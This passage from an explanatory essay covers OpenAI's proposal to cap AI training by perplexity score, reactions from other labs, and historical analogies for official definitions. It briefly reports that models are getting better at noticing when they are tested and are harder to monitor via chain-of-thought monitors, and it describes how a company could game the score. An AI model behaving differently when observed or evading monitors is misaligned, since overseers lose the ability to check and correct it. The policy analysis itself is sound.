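The compute thresholds in EU and Californian law are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to the model's capability. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based on how well a trained model predicts text. The proposal appeared on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Neither post depends on a definition of AGI. Under Pachocki's proposal, a model would reach a limit when it reached a certain score, whether or not people called it AGI.

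### Scoring a model's predictions

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Log-perplexity is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity L, is about 0.77. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.15, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing each time between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

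If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as machine-learning researchers normally do, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.69, and a recent model's 0.76 is about 2.14. This difference compounds with each token, so over ten tokens the recent model gives the actual text about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

Developers calculate this score for a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. They then use other methods, such as reinforcement learning, to make it reason and follow instructions. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that the later methods mostly bring them out. He therefore thinks a measure based on perplexity could serve as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

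OpenAI runs the test on its own computer code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of its training data. Pachocki chose these scores because OpenAI relies on them most, but he accepts that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. It could also be a poor guide to those of a new model trained mainly on medical records or conversation. Krakauer found that models' benchmark scores share a strong common factor, which is some reason to think that one kind of text can stand in for others, but those models had been trained in broadly similar ways.

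### Abilities that appeared without warning

Pachocki links particular scores to particular abilities. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: useful reasoning in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
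| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | Further new abilities of an unknown kind |

The models' ability in mathematics surprised OpenAI. Its researchers had been giving them open problems for more than a year. When they switched to a model that scored about 0.76, answers to questions that some of them had long thought about began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, says in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear where.

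This makes it hard to choose a limit. If developers knew that models became able to do something dangerous at 0.71, they could agree to stop at 0.72. As things are, 0.72 might be far too cautious or already too late. Measuring perplexity more precisely wouldn't help, because developers don't know how the score relates to abilities. The window Pachocki is worried about includes 0.693, where perplexity is exactly 2. There is no evidence that anything changes at that point, although it would be an easy limit to remember.

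Unpredictable abilities are a good reason to set several limits close together. With limits at 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70, developers would have three chances instead of one to stop and look for unexpected abilities. Pachocki wants a series of limits but doesn't say how far apart they should be.

Mowshowitz doubts that the fall in perplexity explains the jump in mathematics. The two happened together, but nearly everything about AI models improves over time. OpenAI's own graph supports his doubt, since it shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to reasoning and other training after the first stage. GPT-5, which came out between the two models, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. A perplexity limit slightly below GPT-4's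 score would probably have allowed most of that improvement.

Researchers could test Pachocki's claim by giving the same further training to two models that have the same perplexity but come from different companies, then comparing what they can do. If only one could prove new theorems, perplexity would have failed to measure an important difference between them.

### Waiting for better monitoring

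Under Pachocki's rule, developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Lower scores are better, so a model crosses a limit when its score falls below it. A developer can measure the score repeatedly during a training run and stop before it reaches the limit, so the rule could apply before a new model is finished.

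His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors, often AI models themselves, read the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers and look for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Pachocki expects the main current checks on models' behaviour to become less reliable, partly because models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. Altman and Brockman also say models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on this problem.

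Monitoring is a sensible condition when nobody knows which ability models will develop next. A test for skill at designing viruses will miss an unexpected skill at fraud, but someone who can follow a model's reasoning might notice either.

The urgency comes from a feedback loop. Boaz Barak of OpenAI summarised it after the essay appeared, saying that clever ideas lower the score and that models with lower scores are better at producing clever ideas. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. OpenAI's scores already improved much faster in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He expects AI to speed up work on monitoring too, but not by enough to keep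 up.

Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Perplexity is an odd scale for this because neither post gives a score for people. A log-perplexity of 0.76 shows only how a model compares with other models, whereas an IQ of 130 shows how a person compares with the rest of the population. OpenAI would need another measure to show how far a model was above the human level, and Altman and Brockman leave society to decide how large that gap may be.

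### No first limit, checker or penalty

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (PYMNTS) notes that Pachocki's earlier essay also set no first limit, and no date. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) relays a Reuters report that he didn't specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

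Companies will care which limit they agree on because some have more capable models than others. Suppose the leading company is at 0.75 and a rival is at 0.82, where a lower number means a more capable model. A limit of 0.74 would stop the leader almost at once and give the rival time to catch up, while a limit of 0.68 would let both continue for longer and let the leader stay ahead. Both companies might still prefer any limit in that range to none. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's decision to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost", and a shared rule would spread that burden across companies.

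A checker would need a suitable text. OpenAI's is private, and if the company published it, other developers' models could learn it during training and score too well. A company close to a limit would instead be tempted to make its model score badly. For example, it could leave some code out of the training data so that the model predicted code badly while still improving at everything else. An outside body with a secret and varied collection of texts could make this harder, but companies would have to let it test their closely guarded models.

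Without a penalty, a company that broke the agreement would move ahead while the others waited. Hindustan Times also asks whether developers of open-weight models would accept a cap. Anyone can download these models, so nobody could recall every copy of one that crossed the limit. Altman hopes to build on the White House accord, under which he said companies had agreed to establish safety standards. He said discussing perplexity could help them do it.

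### Comparing one company's score with another's

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity. The first is that companies are hard to compare because they train and test their models on different data. Their tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may also differ. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 250 for each. If one company's tokeniser cuts the passage into 320 tokens, its model scores 250/320, or 0.78. If the other company's tokeniser cuts it into 280 longer tokens, its model scores 250/280, or 0.89, and looks much worse.

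Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total number of bits by the number of bytes in the passage, which gives about 0.36 for both models. It removes the effect of different tokenisers, but developers would still have to agree on the text.

The same problem could affect OpenAI's own graph. The company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the scores may not correct for this. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, which tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. If OpenAI made no correction, the later models would look slightly worse than they should, and progress since GPT-4 would be greater than the graph shows.

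Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text sample is small. OpenAI could check by scoring the same models on several other collections of text. If the steep improvement in 2026 appeared in all of them, it would be hard to attribute to one sample of code.

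A model's score also can't fall below a certain floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error that any model could remove. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only about a sixth. Pachocki expects that near the floor, small improvements in the score will mean large gains in intelligence. Equal steps between limits could therefore allow bigger and bigger changes in what models can do.

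Perplexity's most serious weakness as a safety limit is that it doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. A company could stop pretraining at the limit and keep improving its model with more reinforcement learning, better tools or more reasoning time. PYMNTS also reports that Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. If programmers often repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts their code well will predict the mistake too.

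In reply, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other evaluations. This would catch some of the later gains, but developers would then have to decide what to do when a model crossed some limits and not others. They could require a company to stop when its model crossed any one limit, or only when it had crossed all of them, and the first rule would be far stricter.

Despite these faults, perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute. A person at METR who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of the same compute. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on.

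### Replies from Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft quickly published a score of 0.819 for its new base model, which it had tested on OpenAI's code with OpenAI's permission. Suleyman described the score as in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable because the companies use the same tokeniser. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft's model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion at a time, and was trained on 16,000 chips for 38 days.

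This shows that two developers can compare scores when they want to, but Microsoft isn't a typical rival. It owns a large part of OpenAI and has a licence to its technology. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test data "a special case". He promised to keep sharing Microsoft's progress and welcomed the proposal as a step towards coordination, but he didn't commit to a limit.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gave its pretraining scores over time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called the measure an excellent research tool and said he was eager to work on shared ones. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing AI would have to address them. He also stressed that the measure doesn't depend on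 reinforcement learning, the training stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

Anthropic's chief executive set out a different plan earlier on the day of Altman and Brockman's post. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law under which a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Like OpenAI, he gives no values for the thresholds. The main difference is that he doesn't think self-regulation is enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

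Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day period for its own new frontier models and has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Like the dates that replaced the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a waiting period is easy to check. People could still dispute whether a new model was "much more capable" than the last one, though a perplexity score might help settle that.

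### The level that OpenAI declared by itself

OpenAI had applied a threshold of its own a few months earlier. On 1 September 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. It didn't need any other company's consent, because it decides which of its internal rules apply to its models.

The level concerns what a model can do in one field, so testers can look directly for the ability that worries them. They couldn't tell from a perplexity of 0.76 whether a model can break into a power station's computers. But OpenAI's designation bound only OpenAI. Another developer with an equally dangerous model could use a different definition or announce nothing. OpenAI also had mixed incentives in judging its own model, since a "Critical" label makes restrictions more likely but also advertises the model's power.

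A company can tell that a model has reached such a level only once the ability exists or is close enough to test for. A perplexity limit could stop training earlier. OpenAI saw transformative cybersecurity abilities emerge at scores below 0.8. If developers had agreed in 2025 to stop at 0.8, they would have had to improve their monitoring before training those models, but nobody knew then that 0.8 was a good place to stop.

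## How planets, death and recessions were given official definitions

Astronomers, doctors, economists and geologists have also had to decide where a category begins. Unlike OpenAI with its "Critical" level, they relied on bodies with some claim to represent other people. Some of these bodies had much better evidence than others, but the lines with the best evidence weren't always the least disputed.

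### How Pluto lost its place

Astronomers had already shortened the list of planets once, without a vote. When Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres between Mars and Jupiter in 1801, they welcomed it as a missing planet, and for decades textbooks listed it and three similar bodies as planets. By 1851 astronomers knew of 15 such bodies and began numbering them in order of discovery. Soter (2006), in *What is a Planet?*, treats the numbering as the point when astronomers accepted that asteroids were not planets.

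Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930, and for six decades it seemed to be the only object of its kind. From 1992 astronomers found many other icy bodies beyond Neptune, and in 2005 Mike Brown's team discovered Eris, which has about 27% more mass than Pluto. It was hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which has ruled on the names of planets and moons since 1919, decided what counts as a planet. Its president, Ekers (2006), acknowledged in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* that no national or international law could enforce its decisions. Perek (2006), in *The IAU Resolutions on Planet Definition*, reports that a first working group agreed on the science but not on Pluto's status. The IAU then appointed a committee that included a historian and a popular science writer, and asked it to balance scientific facts with "the need for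 social acceptance".

The draft definition that the IAU (2006) published on 16 August would have given the solar system 12 planets. It kept Pluto and added Ceres, Eris and Pluto's largest moon. Eight days later, members meeting in Prague adopted a different definition, which requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". A body that meets the first two conditions but not the third is a dwarf planet, unless it is a moon.

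The IAU recorded that the definition passed "with a great majority", but it didn't count the votes. It did count the votes on making Pluto the prototype of a new class of objects, which were 237 in favour, 157 against and 17 abstentions, a total of 411. Perek gives 30 abstentions, which would make the total 424, the number of voters that critics usually cite. He also says nobody officially established how many members in the room were entitled to vote.

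Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, called it "absurd" that only 424 of some 10,000 professional astronomers could vote, according to Space.com's *Pluto Demoted*. Cowing (2006), in *Inside Pluto's Demotion*, gives the IAU's membership as 8,857, so fewer than 5% of members took part. The Space Review replied that a vote after a week of intense argument was a better way to decide than aggressive email campaigns. Low turnout matters less if the voters are representative of other astronomers, but there is some reason to doubt that they were. Astronomy's *It's official* reports that the world's largest group of planetary scientists, with 1,300 members, had recommended the earlier draft.

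### A gap that astronomers could measure

The third condition rests on an unusually clear measurement, though it sounds vague. Soter divided each body's mass by the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. Ceres has about a quarter of the asteroid belt's mass, so its ratio is a quarter divided by three-quarters, or about one-third. Mars has the lowest ratio of any planet, at 5,100. No known body in the solar system falls between the two. Soter suggested a cut-off of 100, but said that anything from about 10 to 1,000 would work.

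Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, found a similar gap by another method. He estimated whether a body is massive enough to clear its zone during the lifetime of its star. For bodies orbiting the Sun, his test comes to roughly:

Π = M / (0.0012 × a^(9/8))

Here M is the body's mass compared with the Earth's, and a is its distance from the Sun compared with the Earth's. A planet must score more than 1. Mars scores 54, Ceres 0.04, Pluto 0.028 and Eris 0.02. Margot also tried allowing only a tenth of the star's lifetime, which makes the test about six times as strict. None of the bodies he considered changed class.

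There is no such gap in shape. Soter points out that the asteroid Vesta is visibly not a sphere, although it is larger than Saturn's moon Mimas, which looks round. A body's shape could deviate from balance with gravity by 1% or 10%, and there is no natural cutoff for "nearly round". The IAU therefore drew the line between planets and dwarf planets at a gap, where it has needed no rulings on borderline cases. The line between dwarf planets and smaller bodies crosses a continuum, and the IAU promised a separate process to assign borderline cases there.

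Some objections to the third condition, that a planet must have cleared its neighbourhood, are weaker than they look. Stern complained that Jupiter fails it too, because it shares its orbit with 50,000 asteroids. Margot answers that no planet can ever clear its zone completely, and that the IAU meant that a planet must dominate it. A critic in National Geographic says the voters relied on a measure of dominance that they "hadn't created yet". The voters hadn't adopted a measure, but Stern himself and Harold Levison had published one in 2002. They found a gap of five orders of magnitude between the bodies they called "überplanets" and those they called "unterplanets". So Stern accepted the gap but not the decision to reserve the word "planet" for one side of it.

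A better objection is that dominance depends on a body's location. By Margot's formula, Pluto would score about 1.8 at the Earth's distance from the Sun and count as a planet, while Mercury would score about 0.7 at Pluto's distance and fail. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon told Nature that a planet should be defined by its own properties, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Could Pluto Once Again Be Considered a Planet?* He pointed out that a swarm of small objects surrounded the Earth for its first several hundred million years. The rule also covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, but *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (2025) counts more than 6,500 known planets around other stars.

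The gap doesn't refute Grinspoon's objection, because it shows where to divide bodies by dominance, not whether to divide them that way. Someone who studies orbits has good reason to care how a body affects its neighbours, but a definition that groups Pluto with Mars is more useful for studying glaciers and volcanoes.

This may explain why many planetary scientists have ignored the IAU. Within days of the vote, some signed a petition saying they didn't agree with the definition and wouldn't use it, according to SpaceRef's *Planetary Scientists and Astronomers Oppose New Planet Definition*. Philip Metzger and colleagues later searched two centuries of research and found that scientists had hardly ever used orbit-clearing to define planets, Exame's *A Nasa quer Plutão de volta* (2026) reported. A second study, co-written by Stern, found that definitions based on a body's internal properties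 were the most common. Such a definition would probably give the solar system more than 150 planets, including large moons.

Pluto's official status has nevertheless lasted for 20 years. In April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he wanted to "make Pluto a planet again". Scientific American noted that he was answering a senator from Kansas, Tombaugh's home state. Down To Earth's *20 years of being an outcast* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants the president to do it by executive order. Pearson's *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t* (2026) found no sign that the IAU would reopen the question. Brown told the Taipei Times (2026) that "we decided long ago that the moon is not a planet", which rules out Pluto too. He was appealing to an older convention, and it is reasonable to keep settled usage when the facts are no longer in dispute.

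### When a patient counts as dead

The definition of death changed because ventilators separated signs of death that had always occurred together. Before ventilators, a person whose brain stopped working stopped breathing within minutes, and the heart stopped soon after. By the 1960s, a ventilator could keep the heart beating long after the brain had been destroyed. In December 1967, Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, which gave surgeons a new reason to want organs from such patients.

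Harvard Medical School set up a committee the following month, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher. Most of its 13 members were doctors, but it also included a lawyer, a historian and a theologian. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, appeared in August 1968. It told doctors to check that a patient didn't respond even to intense pain, had no reflexes, and didn't move or breathe unaided. If they could, they should confirm the result with a flat recording of the brain's electrical activity. They were also to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They first had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs in someone who may recover.

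The committee openly gave two practical reasons for changing the definition, neither of which is evidence about what death is. Patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on their families and hospitals, and outdated criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. Historians who read the committee's papers found that an earlier draft had stated the need for organs more bluntly. The wording changed after the dean of the medical school objected that the committee would seem to be redefining death to get organs.

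The medical evidence still mattered a great deal. Doctors can check whether patients who meet the criteria ever wake up or breathe again, and when the tests are done properly, they don't. This supports predicting that the patient won't recover. The committee went further and proposed treating the patient as already dead, which no follow-up study could confirm or refute.

In 1981 a presidential commission recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which most US states adopted in some form. Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. The commission argued that without the brain the body stops working as an integrated whole. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this biological claim by collecting cases of bodies that had survived for weeks or months after a diagnosis of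 brain death, including one that had lasted more than 14 years. In 2008 a later presidential council accepted that the commission's argument had failed, but kept the definition and defended it with a new argument.

Whether a person is legally dead can also depend on the state. In December 2013 doctors in California declared Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old girl, dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which allows people to reject brain death on religious grounds. The move did not change the condition of her brain, but she was legally alive in New Jersey while still legally dead in California until her heart stopped in 2018.

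Lawyers and doctors have since tried to rewrite the Act and failed. Many patients who meet the usual tests for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls some hormones, so they haven't lost *all* functions of the entire brain. People disagreed about whether to change the law to match the tests or make the tests stricter to match the law. They also disagreed about whether "irreversible" should become "permanent", and whether doctors should need a family's consent before testing. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, suspended the work in September 2023 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

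Hospitals kept declaring deaths. The Act requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards, and weeks after the suspension several medical societies published new guidelines that allow doctors to diagnose brain death even if the hypothalamus still works. Doctors can therefore update the tests without waiting for legislators, though the tests now match the wording of the law rather poorly.

### Dating a recession after the event

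Output, employment and incomes can fall by any amount, so no obvious point separates a bad few months from a recession. In the United States, most economists accept the dates set by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. The NBER published its first dates in 1929, according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *Declaring a recession*.

The NBER committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A popular rule instead counts two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP). NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains that depth, diffusion and duration must each be present to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weaker result on another. This approach falls between averaging the three and counting only the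 lowest score. The NBER gives no formula for the trade-off.

The 2020 recession tested this approach. The pandemic closed much of the economy in March, and on 8 June the committee announced that activity had peaked in February. It had only about three months of data after the peak (Conversable Economist, 2020), but it judged the fall deep and widespread enough to count as a recession even if it proved short. Anyone using the two-quarter rule would have had to wait until the end of July for the second quarter's GDP.

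The recession did turn out to be short. In July 2021 the committee dated its end to April 2020, two months after the peak. The average for recessions since 1945 is 10.3 months, according to NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions*. The recession was already over when the committee announced that it had begun, and the committee took another 13 months to announce that it had ended. Under a strict minimum length, such as six months, the sharpest fall in employment since the 1930s wouldn't have counted as a recession.

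Such delays are normal. According to the NBER, the committee dated the July 1990 peak in April 1991, and it didn't decide until July 2003 that a recession had ended in November 2001. The committee takes this long partly because it has to judge which month best represents the whole economy. Hall shows in *The business cycle dating process* that real income peaked in July 1990 but other series turned at different times. The committee also waits for statistical agencies to revise their early estimates.

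The delay makes the dates almost useless for deciding whether to cut interest rates, but it doesn't matter to a historian comparing recessions. In 2022 the disagreement with the popular rule became a political issue. GDP had fallen in the first quarter, and one widely followed estimate suggested it would fall again. Financial Advisor's *There's No U.S. Recession Until an Obscure Panel of Eggheads Says It* explained that the committee looks at six monthly series, including employment and consumer spending. The NBER's chronology shows no recession that year. The committee's decision doesn't stop people from using the two-quarter rule to call a period a recession.

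### The epoch that geologists refused

Geologists divide a continuous record of rock, usually at a layer where a clear change appears. In 2009 they set up a working group on the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch defined by human effects on the planet. After more than a decade, the group proposed that the epoch began in 1952, when fallout from hydrogen bomb tests left plutonium around the world. Its proposed reference point was the mud at the bottom of Crawford Lake in Ontario, which settles in distinct yearly layers.

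The group had a precise marker, but in March 2024 the subcommission responsible for recent geological time rejected the proposed Anthropocene epoch by 12 votes to 4. Opponents accepted the evidence of plutonium and human influence, but many thought that farming, deforestation and industry had begun to transform the planet long before 1952, at different times in different places. Some preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", a looser category that needs no single starting date. An epoch of about 70 years would also be odd beside the Holocene, the current epoch, which began 11,700 years ago.

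The subcommission's chair and one of its vice-chairs argued that the vote had broken the rules, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result later that month. It added that people would go on using the word "Anthropocene" informally. Researchers can still write about the Anthropocene as they did before, though it has no formal place on the geological time scale.

This refusal shows that a precise measurement can fail to settle a definition. The plutonium let geologists date the start of bomb fallout very well, but most of the voters thought the proposal was about more than fallout. A sudden jump in AI benchmark scores could be just as easy to date, and people could still reasonably deny that it marked the start of general AI.

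### Why some lines held better than others

All four decisions came from bodies with an established role, which at least gave people one official answer to accept or reject. A measured gap separates Mars from Pluto, so astronomers haven't had to argue about whether the two belong together. Economists have no comparable gap, yet their recession dates face far less organised opposition than the definition of a planet does, probably because people need the two lines for different purposes.

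Economists comparing recessions need to use the same dates, and any reasonable set is better than having each researcher choose their own. Doctors need to know whether they may switch off a ventilator or remove an organ, so the definition of death has survived despite its disputed rationale, because hospitals can't wait for philosophers to agree. A planetary scientist can call Pluto a planet with almost no effect on their work. Stern claims in Science Friday's *NASA Wants To Make Pluto A Planet Again By Trump Decree* that his colleagues "walked away from that IAU decision a long time ago".

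It also helps to be able to change part of a rule without reopening all of it. Doctors can revise their tests under an unchanged statute, and the NBER can look at new data series without changing its definition. The planet definition is harder to adjust because the conditions are in the resolution itself. Three scientists proposed a more measurable version based on mass in 2024, and Halk TV's *2006'da kapı dışarı edilmişti* notes that Pluto would fail that too. Adopting it could fix the problem of planets around other stars, but it would require another vote and revive the old arguments about Pluto.

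Searle's formula for social status only partly fits these cases. Acceptance can make a patient legally dead or Pluto officially a dwarf planet, but it can't restore the patient's brain function or clear other objects from Pluto's orbit.

### Comparisons that writers on AI have made

SAE International, an engineering association, created the driving-automation levels that Morris and colleagues took as their model. The levels have given carmakers and regulators a common vocabulary, but they don't grade how well a car drives compared with people. SAE also says that no complete set of tests can establish a feature's level, which depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. In practice, the company that sells the car assigns the level. If AI developers assigned AGI levels to their own systems in the same way, the main problem would remain unsolved.

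In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the first nuclear test as a parallel for AGI. The bomb's explosion was obvious without a committee's ruling, and they expect no comparable moment for AGI. Greg Brockman has suggested that people may look back on Astra as the model that began the AGI era. That is closer to how economists date recessions, though he didn't make that comparison. A date set in hindsight might serve historians well, but it would be useless for a safety limit that has to stop a training run before it finishes.

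None of the four bodies was judging a product whose maker stood to gain from the decision. A developer that knows what a test measures can train a model for it, whereas Pluto's mass doesn't change when astronomers publish a formula. Outsiders also had their own access to the evidence, since any observatory can study Pluto and anyone can download employment figures. Only OpenAI can see all of Astra's private reasoning and training data.

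Some people still had a stake in the outcome. A government facing an election would rather not have a recession declared, but the NBER committee can declare one anyway because the government doesn't appoint its members. Death comes closest to the problem with AI, since a transplant team may need a patient to be declared dead before it can operate. The Harvard committee, whose members included the transplant surgeon Joseph Murray, recommended that the doctors who declare a death have no part in any later transplant. A hospital can follow that rule by calling in another doctor to examine the patient independently, whereas an outside examiner of an AI model would usually need the developer's permission.

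## Who could declare a threshold, and by what procedure

The International Astronomical Union and the NBER's dating committee had long held recognised roles when they ruled on Pluto and the 2020 recession. No organisation has a comparable role for AI. A government that wanted an official AGI threshold would have to choose somebody to apply it and write a procedure for them to follow. These choices depend on each other, since a developer judging its own system needs far more checks than a court does.

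### The parts of a procedure

A hypothetical law would pay to retrain office workers once AI could do most office work. The table lists the decisions legislators would have to make, with one possible answer for each.

| Part | Possible answer in the retraining law |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Start retraining before large numbers of office workers lose their jobs |
| Trigger | A ministry, a trade union or a developer can open a case |
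| Evidence | An accredited laboratory tests the system on 500 office tasks |
| Decision rule | Declare if the system probably matches the median office worker on 80% of the tasks |
| Published reasons | Results, reasoning and any dissent, but not the secret test questions |
| Appeal | Anyone affected can go to court within 60 days |
| Revision | A new task list every two years, for later cases only |
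| Consequence | The retraining fund opens |

Deciding who can open a case deserves as much care as designing the test. If a union can open one, the process doesn't have to wait for the company that built the system. Under the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, the expert panel had to wait for OpenAI to declare AGI. Revisions to the test apply only to later cases so that a ministry short of money can't add harder tasks whenever a system is about to pass.

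It also helps to give a declaration only one consequence. If a single declaration opened the retraining fund, ended a commercial licence and stopped a training run, investors and safety campaigners would fight over a task list meant for office workers.

The decider also has to specify which version of a system the verdict covers. Jerome Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, wants continuous auditing because he expects AGI to keep rewriting its own code. Developers can already give a model new tools after it has been tested. A less demanding rule would require a new test after any substantial change, but it would need a definition of "substantial".

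### How sure the decider should be

Tests will rarely leave the decider certain. Suppose that, given the evidence, the probability that a system meets the standard is p. A false declaration costs F and a missed one costs M. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not declaring has an expected cost of p × M. Declaring is therefore cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed declaration is four times as bad as a false one, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. That might suit a safety rule, where a false declaration leads to some unnecessary inspections and a missed one leaves a dangerous system uninspected. In a contract where a declaration permanently ends one company's rights, a false declaration could be four times as bad as a missed one, which would put the cut-off at 80%. A historian who thinks both mistakes are equally bad should use 50%.

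Suppose the tests show a 40% probability that the system has crossed the line. The safety inspector should declare that it has, while the contract panel and the historian shouldn't. All three can agree about the system, the evidence and the definition, and still be right to answer differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar point without the formula, noting that some false positives are acceptable in a rule meant to trigger early protection but not in a rule for settling disputes.

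The cut-off also depends on whose costs count. Suppose a false declaration costs the developer $100 million in delays and costs nobody else anything, while a missed declaration costs the developer $25 million in legal claims and the public $375 million. A developer that counts only its own costs should declare when the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 80%. If everyone's costs count, the cut-off is 20%. Between those figures, a developer could report its test results honestly and still follow its own interests by not declaring, which would be the wrong decision for the public.

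The decider often has a third option, to run more tests. If F is $10 million, M is $40 million and the probability is 15%, declaring has an expected cost of $8.5 million and not declaring has one of $6 million. A further test certain to give the right answer would be worth up to $6 million. That value would peak at $8 million at the 20% cut-off and would be only $0.8 million at 2%. More testing is most useful near the cut-off, if the delay does little harm.

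Nobody knows F or M precisely for advanced AI, but a rough range can be enough. If M is between three and nine times F, the cut-off is between 10% and 25%. At a probability of 40%, which is above that whole range, the decider should declare. At 15%, the answer depends on a better estimate of M relative to F.

The rule doesn't work with a vague definition. If panel members are unsure because they disagree about whether "most tasks" means 51% or 90%, they have no single probability to estimate until they settle the definition.

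### Auditing a definition

J. E. Aguilera Briones, of the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, designed a procedure for checking whether a definition is ready for this kind of use. It is called DAF-AGI and appears in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. It doesn't determine whether a system is AGI. Instead, it rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

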